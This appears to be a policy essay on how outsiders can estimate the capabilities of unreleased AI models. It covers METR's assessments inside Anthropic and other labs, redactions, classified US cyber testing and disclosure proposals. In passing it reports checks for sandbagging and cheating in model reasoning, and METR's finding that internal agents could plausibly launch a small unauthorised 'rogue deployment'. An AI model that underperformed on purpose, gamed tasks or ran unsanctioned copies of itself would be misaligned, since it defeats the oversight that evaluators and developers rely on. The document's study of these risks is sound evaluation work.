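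Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw text can check whether a low score reflects what the model can do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make scores too high. This method works only as long as the written reasoning matches what the model is doing.

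METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers are still only the company's own claims, but a false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than an omission from a report, which the company can call an oversight.

Internal documents can reveal mistakes that no test of the model would find. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and that the survey was too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed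 because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An evaluator with the full documents can also check what the company has withheld from the public. In 2025, METR compared public and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It judged that the company's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For a review in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But a company can leave evidence out of a report without marking a gap. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites, and that METR did not check whether excluding it was appropriate.

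Evaluators get the most extensive access when they work inside the company. By June 2026, METR had placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks, with access to internal systems, and it later took part in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both projects tested how the companies monitor their AI agents, not how capable the models were. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

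Evaluators who work inside a company don't automatically get other forms of access. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews. From these sources, it learned far more about Anthropic's progress than AISI knew about OpenAI's. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it had only read the results, while AISI had watched an unreleased model work.

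### Internal models at four companies

Testing models one at a time before launch leaves gaps between launches. In November 2025 METR described a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a report on the industry. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its findings in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. This kind of assessment can cover a model that is never generally released, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

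According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had given companies that right.

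METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected them to get substantially better at this within months.

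No public benchmark could have supplied the negative half of that finding. METR had the companies' strongest models, so it could draw conclusions about the limit of what existed at those four companies in early 2026. The claim still depends on good elicitation and on each company having provided its best model. It is also a judgement about a complicated scenario, so it can't be converted into a benchmark score or a number of months.

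Until a company had approved any of its non-public information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Readers know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether another withdrew. If companies with worrying results were more likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look safer than it was. It is therefore safest to apply METR's conclusions only to the four named companies.

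METR discloses that its relationships with the companies affected the text. It offered the silent exit partly to keep those relationships strong, and it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so the text does not show these removals.

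METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, which matters to anyone estimating the gap between internal and public models. It had access to internal models from four leading developers in the same month, nearly ideal data for estimating A, the best existing performance. But comparing companies would have made the next round of access harder to get, and the public report gives a shared verdict instead of a ranking.

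### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next big assessment examined a single company in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half people worked full-time, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with one or two weeks for a test of a single model. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens for the work.

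METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

This means that the same delay before release now gives an unreleased model a larger lead. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the earlier rate would have been about 15. A model three months ahead of public models would have led by about 4 points at the earlier rate and would now lead by about 7.

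METR could include unreleased models in the trend because it dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Brinsa points out that this puts a model that never launched on the same timeline as those that did. Dating models this way also avoids the distortion that a changing release delay causes in METR's public time-horizon chart.

The 1.9 is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes it look, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on an overall judgement of about two for tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

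METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers, and the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The early scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only made up for those low scores and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic did, in which case the combined trend is a poor measure of Anthropic's own progress.

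In a new comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page started in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings with what may be a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's trend shows no such change until late 2025. On this view, each company doubled its pace once, at different times and perhaps for the same reason. The industry's best scores had already begun rising faster in 2024, so adding other developers to the analysis would make the later change look smaller.

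That account also challenges METR's explanation of the speed-up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been improving at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. But nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and it confidently rules out faster growth in computing power for training. It based its view that AI had become the main cause a year later partly on evidence that the public can't see.

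The unreleased models also help show whether the faster pace would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that argument much harder, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. The internal scores are therefore good evidence that progress continued at a faster pace after the jump, but weaker evidence that the pace doubled.

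METR's interviews produced more explanations than measurements. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls, the average estimate was that the best internal model made staff about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for computing time, so even if staff do work 12 times as fast, models may be improving only twice as fast.

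### What a reader can learn from a redaction notice

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. According to the notice at the top of the assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

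Below the notice, METR lists in a table the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. A reader can then mark which findings rest on published numbers.

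Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure most easily, because METR published the chart behind it. Within days, dprkay had redrawn the chart and others were arguing about what it meant. Outsiders can check almost nothing behind the claim that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis, which Mowshowitz regrets. The 80% estimate falls in between, because METR could publish only some of its reasons.

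Readers can't tell from a list of hidden topics which conclusion the evidence supported. For example, if METR saw an estimate of algorithmic progress, readers don't learn whether it was higher or lower than the benchmark trend. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

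METR's overall judgement is about two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That is very close to what the public benchmark data gives by itself, which suggests that the hidden evidence did not move the estimate very far. Some of that evidence may have supported a higher estimate and some a lower one, or it may have given METR more reason to trust the 1.9 than the 1.4. A reader who gives METR's private judgement no weight still has a published estimate above one, but less reason to prefer 1.9 to the lower figures.

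Companies can also limit an assessment in ways that a redaction notice doesn't cover. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic therefore had no text to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR chose to mention it.

How much a company removes is a poor guide to how much power it had, as three of METR's 2026 publications show. The *Frontier Risk Report* appeared first. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms they had agreed before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators. The November assessment followed two weeks later.

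| Publication | What METR had access to | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information from four companies | It could withhold non-public information but not block the report | Supporting details, none important to the conclusions except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | It could redact any part or block the whole review | Nothing |
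| Assessment of Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews | It could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, though METR made small changes after the company's feedback. The review drew on a single document, so it probably contained less worth hiding. Even an unused veto affects what readers see, because under such terms only reviews the company allows are published. If Anthropic had blocked this one, there would have been no notice to read.

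### Two versions of the same risk report

METR's work at Anthropic also gave outsiders a rare chance to learn how a company's public account of its models differed from its private one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period up to 15 July. The report disclosed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. METR read a private version of the report.

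In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private wording as more tentative. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

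The public sentence is literally true if the best estimate was 1.97. But a reader could reasonably take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have reached 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

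The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. In a filing for its stock-market launch in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public text. From that and the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

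The statements are harder to compare because a factor of two can mean different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August claim as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. METR's 1.9 compares the recent pace with an earlier one. If Anthropic's pace doubled, but would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below two, but METR's estimates are so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above it. The published numbers don't show whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was correct in July, but they suggest that the company had little basis for sounding sure.

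METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses capability and danger separately. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version of the report, METR could have disputed Anthropic's reasoning but would not have known that the company's doubts were greater than its public wording suggested.

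METR did not publish the correction until its review of 5 November, 113 days after the date that the risk report described. By METR's recent estimate, that is long enough for the time horizon of the best models to double. By the time outsiders learned how close to the threshold the July models had been, Anthropic was probably using much stronger ones.

### How much readers have to take on trust

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has given METR. METR isn't really independent either. An accountant would have to step aside over ties to a client comparable to those METR has disclosed: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

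The November assessment also reports that one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It relies on donations, so no developer can cut its funding, but a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to take part in the next one.

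These complaints matter for different uses of METR's work. Gyges was responding to a proposal that embedded evaluators verify whether companies keep their promises to slow down. Lack of authority is a serious defect in that role, because an evaluator whom the company can remove can't enforce anything. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know how fast the models are improving. The danger for that reader is that METR went easy on the company, but its record on this is fairly good. It called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate and said that another report understated the company's acceleration.

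In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, METR's Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists must generally trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. Requiring evaluators to publish their reasons also makes careless or overly friendly ones easier to spot. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although it did not publish the prompts it used to analyse the records.

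The November assessment falls well short of that standard. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That reason is believable, but it means the redactions probably removed the details that best explain why progress sped up, since those would also be the most useful to a rival.

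METR's reports do therefore at least show where readers have to rely on trust, but this helps more with some claims than with others. For the speed-up on benchmarks, a sceptic can use the published chart and ignore the rest. For the absence of bottlenecks, a sceptic who knows the evidence is hidden can be careful but can't check the claim. It is still much better for a report to say where it withholds information than to leave readers unaware. Readers of Anthropic's public report in August had no sign that the company's private estimate was so close to two.

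Someone other than METR could also check the full assessment without it being made public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand it from Anthropic. Legislators and their advisers don't build competing models, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would apply to them only if the document leaked.

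## Government tests whose methods and results are classified

METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence. People who work on a classified government test often can't say even that, because disclosing classified information can be a crime. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Some of the most informative results about the strongest models may therefore never reach the public.

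### Why a government would classify a test

A test question can contain a secret. To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, experts have to ask about the steps that are hardest to get right, and a list of those steps would help anyone trying to build one. The grading is also sensitive because a model might piece together a correct answer from public sources, but readers would need an expert to confirm that it would work.

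Cyber tests raise similar problems. A realistic test might use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and publishing the test would reveal it to attackers. A simulated network might copy a real one, such as a power station's control system, and so show how to attack it. Even if the questions stayed secret, publishing which models succeed at which attacks would show a hostile state which model to steal.

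Some good reasons for keeping test details secret don't require classifying them. Leaked questions can inflate scores, and a developer could use a published threshold to tune a model to score just below it. The owner of a private benchmark can guard against both by withholding the questions and the threshold.

### Nuclear weapons, the older example

US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. An AI company therefore can't simply write its own thorough nuclear test. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a top secret system, where government specialists could question it.

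Almost none of the results were made public. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results of these tests, and that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the developer doesn't see its model's full results.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a safeguard that came out of the work, a classifier built with the NNSA that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it was able to share, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial test conversations. In early tests, the classifier sorted 96% of them correctly. That figure doesn't show how much help Claude could give a weapons designer if the classifier failed.

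OpenAI took a different approach with its o1 model in December 2024, using only unclassified questions and publishing the scores. It warned that a complete assessment would need help from the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA. The published scores were useful to readers but covered only the less dangerous part of the subject.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, set up a classified test for cyber abilities. The order of 2 June gave three bodies 60 days to build it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The process has five steps:

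1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers, and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
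5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which can be long before the public release. News reports often describe it as ending at the public release instead. For example, 63 days passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. If the government had received the model 30 days before the partners did, it would have had it 93 days before the public, about three times the lead that those reports imply.

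The order also states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot use the section to block a release, but they keep their other legal powers. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on security. A developer aware of this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary test.

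The order tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That phrase matters most to outside evaluators, but the order doesn't define it or say which researchers qualify. It is also unclear who decides. The sentence that gives the NSA director "such a determination" comes directly after the words about sharing. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd (2026) took it to mean that the director decides what to share, but "such a determination" could refer only to the threshold and to which models reach it.

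Nobody outside the process has a clear way to challenge these decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the article, freedom-of-information requests won't obtain the criteria or the results.

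The test's threshold also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the government could miss models if major developers decline to take part or if its criteria are too narrow.

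### The framework and its participants

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official said that its being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Classification therefore can't be the reason for withholding the framework, and the White House gave no other reason.

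Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the framework's details. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Pressure to publish grew over the following weeks. In a letter, senators asked for public standards and an unclassified explanation of the government's policy on limiting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that agencies were facing a lawsuit by early September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing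 groups that wanted the text released, and notes that the preview had mostly excluded developers of open-source models. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while its smaller rivals have to guess what they require. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Little public information is available about participation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies at a briefing on 4 August, but attendance does not show that a company provided a model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

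Companies were already giving the government early access under other arrangements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. In July, the government worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. These cases make it likely that the largest developers will cooperate, but they don't show that any has joined the new framework.

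The NSA wants access to more models than the order's wording might suggest. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. There is a technical case for testing every model, because an agency that sees only the models their developers suspect are covered could miss a strong one whose developer misjudged it. But the framework is voluntary, so the NSA can't demand access under it.

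### What reaches outside evaluators

If the government announced that an unreleased model was covered, outsiders would learn that the model had reached the threshold. That gives a lower bound on its cyber ability, but they would not know how high the threshold is. They would learn less if the government announced nothing, since a model without the designation may have fallen short of the threshold or may never have been tested.

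Outsiders could estimate the threshold if the government also said whether some released models are covered. In an invented example, one released model is covered and completes 24 steps of a public hacking test, while another is not covered and completes 15. If the public and classified tests rank models in the same order, the threshold probably corresponds to between 15 and 24 steps, and an unreleased model that the government calls covered would probably complete at least 15. A foreign intelligence service could do the same calculation, which gives the NSA a reason to keep even the designations secret.

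Unclassified government tests are a more promising source. The Commerce Department centre responsible for them was called CAISI until the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out on the NIST page of the same name, includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security.

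The centre has published less about American models than that mandate might suggest, but it still publishes some work. Its news list at NIST includes three assessments of individual models since June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. In October, its partnership with Scale AI also produced DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), is therefore too sweeping when it describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

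All three of those assessments cover Chinese models whose developers have published the weights or planned to. Outsiders can download and test such models themselves. They need official results much more for unreleased American models, which they can't test at all.

In August, Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which leaves little for a broader programme. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings.

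### The published assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a government can publish about a dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week later.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

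The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps:

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The assessment includes the number of attempts, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so readers can't tell from the full attacks alone how far behind Kimi K3 is. The ExploitBench result, 0 of 41 against an average of 20 of 41, is much harder to attribute to chance.

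The institutes also explain the test conditions. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, not how much their public versions would help a criminal. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Problems hosting Kimi K3 limited the number of tests, and its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wider margin of error than the others.

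Even this assessment's text doesn't name the American models behind the averages, and some of the institutes' benchmarks are private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more specific. It compares the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Both delays are relative only to models that were already public.

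### Between a secret and a full report

An unclassified summary gives the main findings of a test without the material that could do harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is similar. It combines results from two years of tests, starting in November 2023, and describes how AI abilities are changing without reproducing the tests.

| | Classified result | Unclassified summary | Published assessment |
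|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NNSA tests of Claude | AISI's trends report | Kimi K3 |
| What outsiders learn | That a test took place, at most | Main findings and selected figures | Scores, number of tasks and test conditions |
| What outsiders can check | Nothing | Whether the findings fit public results | The reasoning, and any public benchmark by running it again |
| Use for estimating the best existing performance | None | A rough lower bound, if the conditions are clear | A numerical lower bound |

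A summary of a cyber test can be useful without describing any secret flaw. It could give the model's name and the date, and state whether the safeguards were on, how much computing the model could use, and whether people helped. It should also define success. With these facts, the public would know whether Mythos broke into classified systems or only found weaknesses in them, a point on which two accounts now conflict.

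The agency that writes a summary chooses which findings to include, and readers can't see what it left out. Repeated summaries can also reveal more than any single one. If an agency reported every few months how many of its secret tasks the newest models could solve, a rival could track how quickly the agency's defences were becoming outdated.

### The Federation's proposals and the security case

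In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes that would leave the benchmarks classified. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the group objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

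The Federation's first proposal is to bring in federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centres, which do long-term research for a government agency. There are 42, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation suggests several with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, already work with the agencies concerned, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

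The second proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, which would depend on what an organisation does. A water company or a hospital could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model that might find flaws in its systems.

The first proposal would probably make the test more accurate, because outside experts could find faulty tasks. It would do less to guarantee independence. The research centres don't need the developers' money, but they depend on the agencies that sponsor them, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The proposal also wouldn't by itself give the public any results. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is easier to support, because it would reveal nothing about how the test works.

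Those who want less disclosure can argue that each person or organisation given access is another target for spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that several federal officials have publicly questioned early government access for the same reason. An assessor would need both the secret questions and the model itself, preferably without safeguards, so a thief who got both would have a powerful tool and a guide to its best uses.

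This is a strong argument for keeping the tasks secret and limiting the number of assessors, but a much weaker one against publishing a summary, which doesn't require anyone else to handle the model or the questions. In the Kimi K3 assessment, two governments released detailed cyber scores for a model whose weights were about to become public, which also weakens any claim that such results are too dangerous to publish.

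### What clearances can solve

A security clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see secret information, the holder must also need it for their work and sign a nondisclosure agreement. With a clearance, an outside evaluator could read the secret tasks, check the marking and look for signs of cheating. Classified tests need such checks at least as much as public ones. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI took until 2026 to report that the benchmark's tests often rejected correct solutions. A similar fault in a secret test might last much longer because fewer people could notice it.

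Getting a security clearance often takes months, far longer than the 30-day window, so agencies would have to clear evaluators in advance. US agencies also normally clear only American citizens, which excludes many of the people who test AI models. British officials can see some classified American information through intelligence sharing, but independent researchers in Britain usually can't.

A security clearance can also make it harder for evaluators to publish their other work. An evaluator who has seen the government's classified hacking tasks and later designs a similar public test may need to show that none of its ideas came from the classified one. Some experts may prefer not to see the classified tests for this reason.

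The most basic limit is that a cleared evaluator can check the evidence but can't show it to anyone else. Readers have to trust the evaluator, much as they have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. They would have better reason to do so if the agency agreed in advance that the evaluator could publicly state whether an unclassified summary was fair and whether it left out important evidence. Without that agreement, an evaluator who disagreed with the agency might have to keep quiet.

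Cleared evaluators could also help the people who run public tests by comparing how the same models rank on the classified benchmark and on public ones such as ExploitBench, and publishing only how closely the rankings agree. Close agreement would let outsiders use the public test as a rough substitute for the classified one. If the rankings differed, outsiders would know that public scores were a poor guide to what worries the NSA.

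## What developers must and could disclose about unreleased models

Developers could let outsiders estimate how far an unreleased model is ahead of public models, without giving them access to it, by publishing when staff began using it and how it scores on standard tests. US and European law requires very little of this disclosure, and much of what developers must report goes only to regulators.

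### Facts that would let outsiders estimate the gap

Charnock and colleagues propose a table of disclosures about internally deployed models in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under capabilities, they ask a developer to report:

- how these models relate to its public ones, for example whether they are fine-tuned or distilled versions
- how they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro
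- what share of its internal inference (the computing that runs trained models) goes to them, averaged over the previous month
- broadly, how their abilities differ from those of public models, including sudden gains in areas such as hacking

Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of a developer's internal-public gap. On a given test, the gap is the difference between the scores of its best unreleased model and its best released one, tested under the same conditions. The conditions have to match because a larger token budget for the unreleased model could account for much of the difference. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to saturating RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which would hide part of the gap.

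Knowing how an unreleased model relates to public ones helps readers interpret its scores. A model further trained from a public one is probably only slightly ahead of it, like the pairs of Claude models that dprkay compared. A new generation could be much further ahead, and a smaller public model distilled from it would still be behind it after the launch.

The share of computing is much weaker evidence, because a rising share suggests that a company finds its models useful for its own work but doesn't show how good they are. Some such figures have already leaked. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel cites a letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, about a third of all use of Claude is now inside Anthropic, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. This figure doesn't show whether staff were using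 an unreleased model or one that customers also had.

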